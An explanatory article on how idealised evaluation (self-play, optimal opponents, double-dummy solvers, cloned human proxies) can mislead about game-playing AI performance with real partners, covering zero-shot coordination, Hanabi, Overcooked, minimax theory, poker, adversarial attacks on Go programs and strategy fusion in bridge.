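# Idealised evaluation and performance with real partners in game-playing and multi-agent AI

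## Idealised tests, real partners and the games used to compare them

Researchers who build programs to play games, or to act alongside others, mostly train and score them without people. Games with people are hard to arrange and repeat, so the other player is usually a stand-in: an opponent that never errs, a solver with access to hidden cards, a copy of the program, or a model of a typical player. *Idealised evaluation* scores an action or a program on the assumption that the others behave like such a stand-in. *Partner-facing performance* is the result the program gets with the people or unfamiliar programs it has to play with. The two measures can differ on how good a program is. They can also produce a *ranking reversal*, in which program A scores higher than program B on one test but lower on another.

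Two actions are enough to produce one. Suppose two players share a score, and one of them must choose between A and B without knowing what the partner will do. Action A scores 10 if the partner plays its part and 2 if not. Action B scores 8 and 7. With a perfect partner A wins, 10 to 8. Now let $p$ be the probability that the partner plays its part. The average scores are

$$A: \; 10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p \qquad\qquad B: \; 8p + 7(1-p) = 7 + p$$

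and A is ahead only when $2 + 8p > 7 + p$, which means $p > 5/7$, or about 71%. With a partner who comes through 60% of the time, A averages 6.8 and B averages 7.6, so the order has flipped. With a partner who comes through 80% of the time the averages are 8.4 and 7.8, and the perfect-partner test had the order right after all, though it overrated A by 1.6 points. The threshold comes from what is at stake on each side: A gains 2 points over B when the partner delivers and loses 5 when the partner doesn't, hence 5 out of 7. A test with a perfect partner gives no information about $p$, so it cannot show which side of the threshold a real partner falls on.

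In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models nearly the same game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to name it. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5. Either player can also quit for a point or less. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice meant it with probability $q$, the pair's expected score with the light is $20q - 10$, which beats 5 only when $q$ is above 3/4. But "on" could mean cat or dog, and nothing in the payoffs favours either reading. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In a game with Gemini, GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog and described its reading as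 the natural one. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

### Policies, partners and conventions

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every situation. In a two-player *common-payoff game*, both players receive the same score, and $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the average score when one player follows policy $\pi^1$ and the other follows $\pi^2$. *Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play training as a single process that controls both players and looks for the pair of policies that maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. *Cross-play* pairs two agents from separate training runs. They play once in each seating order, and the cross-play score is the average of the two results.

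An agent can do very well by the self-play measure and badly by this one, because the two players in self-play can rely on a *convention*, a shared but arbitrary rule for acting or for reading a partner's actions, such as driving on the left. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. Robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired. Conventions can be useful, and bridge players could hardly bid without them, but they cause failures when only one of the two players has learned them.

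*Zero-shot coordination* is cooperation with a new partner without any chance to agree on conventions first. Researchers mostly use the term more narrowly, for partners trained in separate runs of the same method. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the aim as good cross-play among rational partners who share minimal assumptions and have no data on each other's behaviour. Ad hoc teamwork is broader, because teammates may be trained by any method or be people. A good cross-play score is therefore evidence of coordination with one kind of unfamiliar partner, and it doesn't necessarily extend to humans.

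A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed policy or population of policies. In the example with A and B, A is the best response to the 80% partner and B to the 60% partner. Hu and colleagues point out that if we could accurately predict what people will do, playing well with them would only require learning a best response to those predictions. This is why researchers are interested in the *human proxy*, a program trained on human play that stands in for a person in training or testing. The simplest way to make one is *behavioural cloning*, which uses recorded games to train a policy to produce the action that the person took in each situation.

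### An optimal opponent, and what a chess evaluation means

A chess engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it values each move by the outcome after the strongest reply it can find. This is a cautious assumption in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that in such games an equilibrium policy, one from which neither player gains by departing alone, has a worst-case guarantee. The corresponding measure is *exploitability*, which is how much a policy loses, relative to the game's value, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Assuming an optimal *partner* is much riskier, because the plan then depends on the other player being good.

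Engines report their evaluation of a position in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns. The number once tracked material fairly closely, but for Stockfish, a leading engine, it now represents a chance of winning. An advantage of 1.0 means a 50% probability of a win, and 0.0 means equal chances and almost certainly a draw. VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, the note on the change, explains that the 50% refers to Stockfish playing itself at the long time limit of the project's own test games. So although the search assumes best replies, the scale describes a game between two copies of the engine.

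People convert such advantages less reliably. The chess site Lichess has its own formula, based on games by players rated around 2300:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

where $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns. At $c = 100$ it gives about 59%. The Stockfish scale, with half the games won and nearly all the others drawn, implies about 75% of the points. Some of that difference may be a matter of units, though. The forum post that compares the two curves, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, is itself a question about which definition of a centipawn Lichess has adopted.

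### Every card visible: bridge

Bridge has four players in two partnerships, with partners sitting opposite each other. Each player is dealt 13 of the 52 cards. Play consists of 13 *tricks*. In each trick, every player plays one card, following the suit of the first card if possible. The highest card of that suit wins unless someone who has no cards of that suit plays a trump, a card of a suit that outranks the others for that deal.

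The auction comes before the play. A bid names a number of tricks above six and a trump suit, or no trumps, so "four spades" commits a side to winning ten tricks with spades as trumps. Bids are the only legitimate way for partners to describe their hands during the auction, and each partnership agrees on a bidding system that gives the bids their meanings. The highest bid becomes the contract. The player on the winning side who first named the contract's suit becomes *declarer*. The opponent on declarer's left leads a card, declarer's partner lays their hand face up as *dummy*, and declarer then chooses the cards for both hands while the other two players defend. Declarer's side scores for making the contract, and the defenders score if it fails. In duplicate bridge, several tables play the same deal, so players can compare what different people did with identical cards.

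A *finesse* is an attempt to win a trick with a card although the opponents hold a higher one. Suppose dummy has the ace and queen of spades, declarer has the seven and two, and one of the defenders has the king. Declarer leads the two without knowing which defender that is. If the next defender to play has the king but doesn't play it, dummy's queen wins. If that defender does play the king, dummy's ace takes it and the queen can win a later trick. If the other defender has the king, it beats the queen.

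*Double-dummy* analysis removes that uncertainty by assuming that every player sees all 52 cards and plays perfectly. When declarer could finesse against either defender for a missing queen, a double-dummy solver always finesses against the right one. A real declarer plays *single-dummy*, working from one hand and the exposed dummy, and must guess or look for clues. Solving many possible layouts double-dummy and averaging the results doesn't fully solve the problem, because the plan can still depend on hidden facts that the player won't know when making the choice. This error is called *strategy fusion*.

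### A copy of the agent: Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five, players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and in each colour there are three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The group tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card placed, up to 25. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. It uses up one of eight hint tokens, and a discard brings one back. Playing a card that doesn't fit costs one of three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of 0. (Much of the early research counted the cards placed before the collapse instead, so averages from different papers are not always comparable.)

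Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate spends a token to point at a single red card, that card is probably playable now, since there was little other reason to mention it. Human players can work this out from scratch, but programs trained together may settle on codes that nobody could work out, such as the colour hint that certain Hanabi agents used to mean "your newest card is playable".

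Testing an agent with a copy of itself assumes that the partner has all of the agent's habits, including its codes. Hand-written programs can make the same assumption. SmartBot, a rule-based Hanabi player, tracks what its teammates know by assuming they follow the same rules it does. When they don't, SmartBot can rule out every possible identity for a card it is holding.

### A simulated partner: Overcooked

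Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version that researchers use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team a reward of 20. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. One kitchen is so cramped that the cooks keep colliding, and in another neither cook can serve a soup alone.

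The rules are easy, but it is hard to predict what the other cook will do. Carroll and colleagues describe a person standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best joint plan is for the person to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the person seems to be going for a dish. An agent that plans for an optimal partner also heads for the dishes, and the pot stays unfilled.

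To get a more realistic stand-in, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen, split the recordings in two, and cloned a separate player from each half. One clone served as a training partner. The other served as the human proxy in the test, and was a *held-out partner* because the agent had not met it in training. This kind of test assumes that real partners behave like the model, which was only roughly true. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made them take a random step. The clones also could not learn during a game, whereas people worked out an agent's fixed routes and got out of the way. For that reason, the test probably underestimated how well inflexible agents would do with people.

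Proxies have since become much better players. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained theirs on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from an online site. Cloning alone was fragile, and teams of clones scored zero in about 71% of three-player games. The researchers then continued training by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the cloned behaviour, which cut the share of zero scores to about 0.3%. The proxies that stand in for people are therefore partly a product of self-play. In the two-player game, the finished proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, which was 3 percentage points lower than the original clone for one proxy and 8 points lower for the other. Dizdarević and colleagues also checked that the proxies gave hints about as often as people do, and they say that the final validation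 has to come from games with people.

### Lower scores, changed orders and disliked partners

An agent can disappoint outside the laboratory in three ways that are easy to confuse: its score can drop with real partners, it can fall behind an agent it used to beat, or people can dislike playing with it. Only the second, a change in the agents' order, is a ranking reversal.

A drop in score may be due more to the partner than to the agent. Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy used in their test. Even that agent scored less with the proxy than self-play agents scored with themselves, because the proxy's mistakes limit what any team can achieve. It is therefore fair to compare an agent's score with the best score possible with the same partner. A drop can also leave the ranking of agents unchanged. With the 80% partner, A and B both score less than they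 do with a perfect partner, but A stays ahead.

Showing that two agents' ranking reverses between two tests requires four scores, one for each agent on each test. Hu and colleagues give a clear example, a game in which two strangers score only if they pull the same lever out of ten. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that pick a 1-point lever do better in self-play, but two that were trained separately can expect only about 0.11 points together, while agents that pick the 0.9 lever still score 0.9.

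People can report disliking a partner even when scores do not differ. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), people clearly preferred SmartBot to a learning-based partner, although the game scores did not differ statistically. *In Pursuit Of Predictive Models Of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger experiment with 241 people, found that measures of the agent itself, such as the variety of its actions and how well it teamed up with other programs, predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did.

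## When strength against an optimal opponent carries over, and when it does not

Planning for a perfect opponent is safe in a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, as in chess, Go and two-player poker. John von Neumann proved the result behind this in 1928. Let $\mu$ be the first player's policy, $\nu$ the second player's, and $R(\mu,\nu)$ the first player's average payoff, so that the second player gets $-R(\mu,\nu)$. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the minimax theorem is

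$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} R(\mu,\nu) \;=\; \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} R(\mu,\nu) \;=\; v$$

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. If players may randomise, the two sides are equal, so announcing a policy in advance is no disadvantage. The number $v$ is the value of the game.

In a zero-sum game, a pair of equilibrium policies $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, known as a Nash equilibrium, satisfies

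$$R(\mu,\nu^*) \;\le\; v \;\le\; R(\mu^*,\nu) \qquad \text{for every } \mu \text{ and } \nu$$

The right-hand inequality guarantees that $\mu^*$ averages at least $v$ against any opponent. If the opponent abandons $\nu^*$ and loses points as a result, the first player gains those points, because the game is zero-sum. In a balanced game $v$ is 0, so an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average against a champion, a beginner or a program with an unusual strategy.

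It also doesn't matter which equilibrium a player has learned. Suppose one training run produces the equilibrium pair $(\mu_1,\nu_1)$ and another produces $(\mu_2,\nu_2)$. Then

$$R(\mu_1,\nu_1) \le R(\mu_1,\nu_2) \le R(\mu_2,\nu_2) \le R(\mu_2,\nu_1) \le R(\mu_1,\nu_1)$$

The chain starts with the first player's payoff when $\mu_1$ plays $\nu_1$. Replacing $\nu_1$ with $\nu_2$ cannot lower that payoff, because $\nu_1$ was the most damaging reply to $\mu_1$. Replacing $\mu_1$ with $\mu_2$ cannot lower it either, because $\mu_2$ is a best response to $\nu_2$. The other two steps repeat this reasoning with the pairs exchanged and return to the starting payoff. All four payoffs are therefore equal, and $\mu_1$ does as well against $\nu_2$ as against the opponent it trained with. This means equilibrium policies are interchangeable, and separately trained programs need no shared convention to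 play each other well.

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show how much depends on whether the players are opposed. In the competitive tree, the program plans for the worst and chooses a branch where it expects 3 points, but it gets 7 because the person errs. In the cooperative tree, the program chooses a branch worth 8 if the person makes the right move. The person errs again, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

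### When both players share the score

In a common-payoff game, the second player receives $R$ instead of $-R$. That one change of sign turns the guarantee around. At an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing alone, so now

$$R(\mu^*,\nu) \;\le\; R(\mu^*,\nu^*) \qquad \text{for every } \nu$$

The equilibrium score is now an upper limit, because a partner who departs from the plan can leave the score unchanged or lower it but can't raise it.

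Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and get 1 point each if they match. It is an equilibrium for both to choose *a*, and also for both to choose *b*. If a player from the *a* pair is matched with a player from the *b* pair, they score nothing, although each plays a policy that was optimal in training.

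In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, so players also have to choose between a high score and an easy match. Self-play settles on a 1-point lever, but the nine are interchangeable, so the choice varies by chance between training runs. If all nine are equally likely, two agents from separate runs match 1 time in 9 and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that agents who have not trained together can identify by its payoff.

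| Policy | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained self-play agent | With a partner that picks the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a 1-point lever | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Pick the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Hu and colleagues' self-play agents chose 1-point levers, while agents trained by Other-Play, the method the paper introduces, chose the 0.9-point lever. Hu and colleagues also note that, oddly, making one lever worth less can raise the score. If all ten levers are worth 1 point, strangers can do no better than choose at random and average 0.1 points. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead, they can both choose it and score 0.9.

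The 0.9 lever isn't safe with every partner, as the middle column shows. Let $s$ be the probability that a stranger picks it, with the stranger otherwise choosing evenly among the 1-point levers. The 0.9 lever then earns $0.9s$ on average and any given 1-point lever earns $(1-s)/9$, so the 0.9 lever earns more when $s$ is above about 11%. A population made up entirely of self-play agents falls below even this low threshold. Hu and colleagues assume that partners are also preparing to meet strangers. People may also have cues that the game's payoffs leave out, such as a lever's position or label.

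A cautious player could instead plan for a hostile partner who wants the pair to fail. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that such a plan still guarantees a minimum expected payoff when the game isn't zero-sum, but every equilibrium gives the player at least that much. With the levers, the best guarantee comes from pulling each 1-point lever about 9.9% of the time and the 0.9 lever about 11% of the time. This guarantees an expected 0.099 points, roughly a ninth of what two players get by both choosing the 0.9 lever.

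### Partly opposed interests

Many dealings between people are partly competitive and partly cooperative. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer has 10 points to divide and offers a responder a whole number of them, at least 1. They split the points as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Both players want a deal, but each wants the larger share.

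A responder who cares only about points accepts 1, because 1 is more than 0. A proposer who plans for that responder offers 1 and keeps 9. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, which *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as a Nash equilibrium that is also an equilibrium in every subgame. Here, the relevant subgame is the responder's decision after hearing the offer.

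A person may refuse 1 point out of 10 as an insult. Suppose a share $a$ of responders refuse it, while everybody accepts 4. Offering 1 then earns $9(1-a)$ on average and offering 4 earns 6, so offering 1 is better only if fewer than a third of responders refuse it. If half refuse, it averages 4.5. Against the idealised responder, who accepts both offers, they earn 9 and 6. Which offer is better therefore depends on the refusal rate in the population, which cannot be worked out from the rules.

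If the responder refuses an offer of 1 point, the responder loses 1 point and the proposer loses 9. Measured in points, refusing is a mistake, but in this game it hurts the proposer more than the responder, whereas a similar mistake in chess would help the opponent.

The ultimatum game has other Nash equilibria besides the one in which the proposer offers 1, and strategies from different equilibria can do badly together. For example, if the responder will refuse anything below 4 and the proposer offers 4, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Subgame perfection rules this pair out because a responder offered 3 would do better to take it. But the threat to refuse works if the responder means it. If a proposer who offers 1 meets a responder who refuses anything below 4, both get nothing.

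### A third player

Adding players can remove the guarantee even when the payoffs still sum to zero, because the points that one opponent gives up may go to another. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 takes $\beta$ points if player 0 relaxes and nothing if player 0 defends. If player 1 attacks player 0 while player 2 attacks player 1, player 2 takes $\beta$ points from player 1. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

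Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everyone scores 0, and this is an equilibrium. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, player 1 gains $\beta$ from player 0 but loses it to player 2, who is still attacking player 1. If both switch, they gain $\beta$ each and player 0 loses $2\beta$. MacQueen and Wright use *vulnerability* for this drop from a policy's score with the original players to its worst score with new ones.

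If player 0 had defended, it would have scored the same 0 points in the original game, and 0 against any other opponents. The equilibrium score therefore doesn't distinguish a policy with no vulnerability from one that can lose $2\beta$. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium policy guarantees at least the game's value.

*Securing Equal Share* (2024) tests self-play in two simple zero-sum games with more than two players. The games are symmetric, so securing an equal share means getting a payoff of at least 0. None of the self-play algorithms could do this consistently in the worst case. In one game, training could end at different equilibria depending on where it started. The other game has a single equilibrium, but a player who follows it can still lose, depending on the opponents.

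Self-play often works in multiplayer games anyway. MacQueen and Wright prove a limit on vulnerability for games that are close to a collection of two-player contests, provided that every equilibrium of the whole game is also nearly an equilibrium of each contest. Offense-Defense fails the second condition because player 1 would attack in a contest with player 0 alone. Their experiments on a small form of poker suggest that self-play ends up among strategies for which the conditions roughly hold. This may explain why self-play programs beat professionals at multiplayer Texas hold 'em without a theoretical guarantee.

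Strength against an optimal opponent is less likely to carry over in games that involve cooperation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) argues that in these games self-play alone can't guarantee good results with humans, even with infinite computing power. For example, an agent that taught itself to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. A milder case has already occurred in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a self-play agent by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues did poorly when it played with six agents built on human data.

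### The safest policy and the best earner

With two opposed players the guarantee sets a floor, but another policy may earn more above it. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, against a population that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Always playing paper earns

$$0.50 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$$

per game. Playing all three equally often, which is the equilibrium, earns 0. By exploitability the order is the other way round. An opponent who always plays scissors takes 1 point per game from the paper player, and nobody can take anything from the uniform player.

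A player can also compromise by playing paper with probability $w$ and the uniform policy otherwise. This earns an average of $0.25w$ against the population but loses an average of $w$ against an opponent who plays scissors, so the potential loss is four times the expected profit. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how many opponents have noticed the habit. If a fraction $a$ of them have noticed and play scissors, always playing paper averages $0.25 - 1.25a$, which beats the uniform policy's average of zero when $a$ is below one fifth.

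The uniform player earns nothing from the population's bias towards rock because rock, paper and scissors all belong to the equilibrium mixture. This follows from a property that Brandl and Brandt (2026) use in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*. For almost all payoff tables, every action in an equilibrium mixture does equally well against an equilibrium opponent, and every action outside it does strictly worse. So equilibrium play profits automatically from moves that an equilibrium player would never make, but not from good moves made in the wrong proportions. Why a rational player should settle for equilibrium play against a naive opponent is an old puzzle, which Brandl and Brandt trace to Daniel Ellsberg's "reluctant duelist" of 1956. Their answer requires only that players stay within the actions of the equilibrium mixture, in any proportions, so it allows playing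 paper every time.

Poker players face the same choice. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that equilibrium play is safe in the two-player game but may win less than it could against opponents who err systematically. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains an agent to exploit such errors in Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions of the game (Leduc uses six cards). The agent won more than its baseline did against every simple scripted opponent. In Leduc, the largest gains came from reckless bettors and bluffers, and there was little to win from very cautious players. The agent came close to breaking even against a computed equilibrium policy in Leduc, so it had given up little safety there for the extra winnings. Real opponents are likely to be harder to exploit than the scripted ones, though.

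The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs entered by researchers and hobbyists in two ways. Carnegie Mellon University explains that one ranking used total winnings, while the other, the "instant run-off", removed the program with the lowest winnings in each round. An organiser's note, *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, describes the run-off score as a program's average win rate against higher-rated opponents only. Winning large sums from weak entrants therefore helps a program in the total-winnings ranking but counts for little in the run-off once those entrants have been removed.

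In the two-player limit hold'em results published by the Computer Poker Research Group (2010), PULPO came first on total winnings, Rockhopper won the run-off, and no program finished in the top three of both. The research group itself entered differently labelled versions of its program Hyperborean in the two events. An equilibrium program could expect to break even or better against each entrant and still finish behind a program that won more from the weak ones. The results don't show exactly how often that happened, because neither ranking measures exploitability and close finishes can be luck. In 2017, the organisers were only a little over 65% confident in the order of the top two on total winnings.

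Head-to-head results do not reveal exploitability either. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports agents for the digital card game *Legends of Code and Magic* that were closely matched against each other, but whose results differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The size of that difference is uncertain because there was only one training run against each agent. Researchers often have only head-to-head results, however. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exact exploitability can be computed in mid-sized games, but that direct matches are the standard measure in large ones.

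### Whether self-play reaches the guarantee

The guarantee holds for equilibrium policies, and a trained program's policy may not be one. A policy with exploitability $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed only $v - \varepsilon$. A long record of wins does not put an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, because the policy may never have faced the opponent best suited to beat it.

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but plain self-play can cycle. A rock player learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and each new version beats the last without becoming harder to exploit. *GARIP* (2026) measured this by freezing self-play agents and training a new opponent against each. Self-play without correction was easier to exploit in games where it cycles. In a board game where it doesn't cycle, it was the hardest to exploit of the methods tested, and the new opponent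 won 25% of games. In Hex on an 11 × 11 board, the new opponents won 89% to 96% of games whatever the method, which the paper attributes to a learner too weak for the game.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) computed exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods designed around equilibrium theory did not outperform simple, generic ones. This result compares how close the methods get to equilibrium, and a program that gets closer than its rivals can still have a serious weakness.

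Go is a severe test because its programs are so strong. Two players place stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by self-play and plays far above the best humans. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn during the training, and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict replies, whereas a self-play program would have used its own.

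Their first opponent, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this strategy and trained a new opponent, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Both opponents lose to human amateurs, even though they beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking of strength can fit all three results.

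This is consistent with the minimax theorem, whose guarantee covers only equilibrium policies. But it shows that superhuman results against people are poor evidence that a policy is near equilibrium. Human experts learned to carry out the ring attack themselves, and according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also works against other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One used an unrelated trick and won 91% of games against a December 2023 network at a superhuman setting, but it won less often when KataGo searched more. Another used a larger ring and won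 56% against a May 2024 network that examined 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also tried an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting, again with a ring. More search made the defender harder to beat, so the training gave some protection, but only against attacks close to those it had seen. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly, and the new one is no harder to handle.

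The affected programs all used the same broad type of neural network, so the researchers built one on a different type, a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat it too. This ruled out the network type as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. When a program plays only against itself, its misjudgements are rarely exposed because its opponent shares them.

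## Bridge programs that judge actions as if every card were visible

Bridge programs choose their cards using a double-dummy solver, which can find the best play of a full deal, with every card exposed, in about a second. Finding the best plan for a declarer who can see only two hands is much harder. The usual compromise is *perfect-information Monte Carlo search*, which David Levy proposed for bridge in 1989. Matthew Ginsberg's GIB, introduced in 1998, was the first strong program to use it.

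Ginsberg (2011), in *GIB*, an account of the program as it stood in 2001, describes how it picks a card:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the auction and the play so far.
2. For each card the program could play and each sampled deal, play that card and let the solver finish the deal.
3. Average the results for each card, and play the card with the highest average.

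If $s(m,d)$ is the double-dummy score of card $m$ in deal $d$, and $w_d$ is the weight given to that deal, the program picks the $m$ that maximises

$$\sum_{d} w_d\, s(m,d)$$

GIB usually sampled 50 deals. It rejected any deal in which its bidding rules would have produced a different auction, and it used weights to account for the play. For example, if a defender with the king would usually have played it but didn't, deals that give this defender the king count for less. The sample therefore reflects much of what a good player would infer. The problem is the second step, in which the solver has the location of every card and can use it for the rest of the deal.

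### A guess that the solver never gets wrong

Suppose declarer has two ways to make a contract. Line X works if declarer finesses against whichever defender holds a missing queen. Line Y works if the defenders' five cards in another suit divide 3–2, which happens in about 68% of deals. The solver finesses the right way in every sampled deal, but a declarer without clues does so in only half of them.

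| | Average over solved deals | Declarer without clues |
|---|---|---|
| Line X: guess the queen | 100% | 50% |
| Line Y: 3–2 break | 68% | 68% |

The program therefore plays X and makes the contract half the time, although Y would make it about two-thirds of the time. Solving more deals doesn't help, because X succeeds in every one. X is the better choice only if declarer can locate the queen more than 68% of the time. The auction may provide good enough clues for that, but the solver's rating of X is 100% with or without them.

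This is strategy fusion, and it comes from taking a maximum and an average in the wrong order. Let $u(\pi,d)$ be declarer's result with plan $\pi$ in deal $d$, against defenders who see everything. For $N$ equally likely deals,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,d)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}u(\pi,d)$$

The left side uses the best plan for each deal separately, as the solver does, while the right side uses one plan for all the deals, as a declarer must. For plans that begin with X, the left side is 1 and the right side is ½. For Y, the two sides are equal. Against such defenders, the error can only make a line look better than it is, and it overrates lines that depend on guesses the most.

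A program with this fault tends to put off guesses. Ginsberg imagines four lines of play. Line A works if West has the queen, line B works if East has it, line C leaves the guess until later, and line D works wherever the queen is. The search correctly rates A and B at 50%, but it rates both C and D at 100% and picks between them at random. If it picks C, the rating drops to 50% when the guess has to be made, and by then D may no longer be possible. The search also assigns no value to gathering information, since the solver already has all of it. An expert might play the other suits first to learn how many cards each defender holds in them before deciding which way to finesse.

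The same error can affect bidding. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives the example of king, jack, ten and seven of spades in one hand and ace, nine, eight and six in the other. The solver always counts four spade tricks, so a program may bid a contract that needs all four, although declarer will take them only about half the time.

Ian Frank and David Basin described strategy fusion in 1998, along with a second fault, *non-locality*, where the best choice at one point in the play can depend on what would happen in a different branch. Cazenave and Ventos illustrate it with three equally likely deals. A defender who can see every card steers the play to one of two positions. In the first position, declarer can choose to win either in deal 1 only or in deals 2 and 3. In the second, declarer can win only in deal 1.

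If the first position is considered alone, declarer's best choice seems to be the one that wins two deals out of three. But if declarer makes that choice, the defender can steer to the first position in deal 1 and to the second position in deals 2 and 3, so declarer loses every time. Declarer does better with the choice that wins only deal 1 in the first position, because it wins that deal wherever the defender steers. Forcing declarer to use the same plan in every deal doesn't fix this error if the program still judges each position separately.

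### Why the method still plays well

Despite these faults, GIB was much stronger than its predecessors. Ginsberg tested it on the 180 declarer problems in Bridge Master, a commercial training program, and it solved 100. Bridge Baron, an older program that didn't use the method, solved 33. At the 1998 world championships, GIB competed against 34 of the best human players in a contest of card-play problems and finished twelfth.

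An inflated rating matters only when it changes the order of the options. If two lines contain the same guess, the solver overrates both by the same amount and still picks the better one. In the example with X and Y, the solver overrated X by 50 points and Y by none, so it ranked X above Y even though Y was actually better by 18 points.

In 2010, Jeffrey Long, Nathan Sturtevant and colleagues used artificial game trees to study when a program can succeed by judging actions as if nothing were hidden. The method did well when play revealed hidden information quickly and when the last few moves seldom changed the winner. Bridge meets the first condition, since declarer sees two more of the defenders' cards with each trick.

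Assuming well-informed defenders is also fairly realistic in bridge. Ginsberg points out that defenders can signal to each other with the cards they play, and that after the first few tricks human defenders make fewer double-dummy mistakes than human declarers. He expects the method to suit other trick-taking games but not poker, where players must exploit what their opponents don't know.

GIB's results with people were less impressive. It played thousands of deals against human opponents on OKBridge, an internet bridge club, and earned a rating close to the club's average. Those games took place before several improvements to GIB. The rating also reflects GIB's bidding, which Ginsberg considered its weakest part, so it doesn't measure card play alone.

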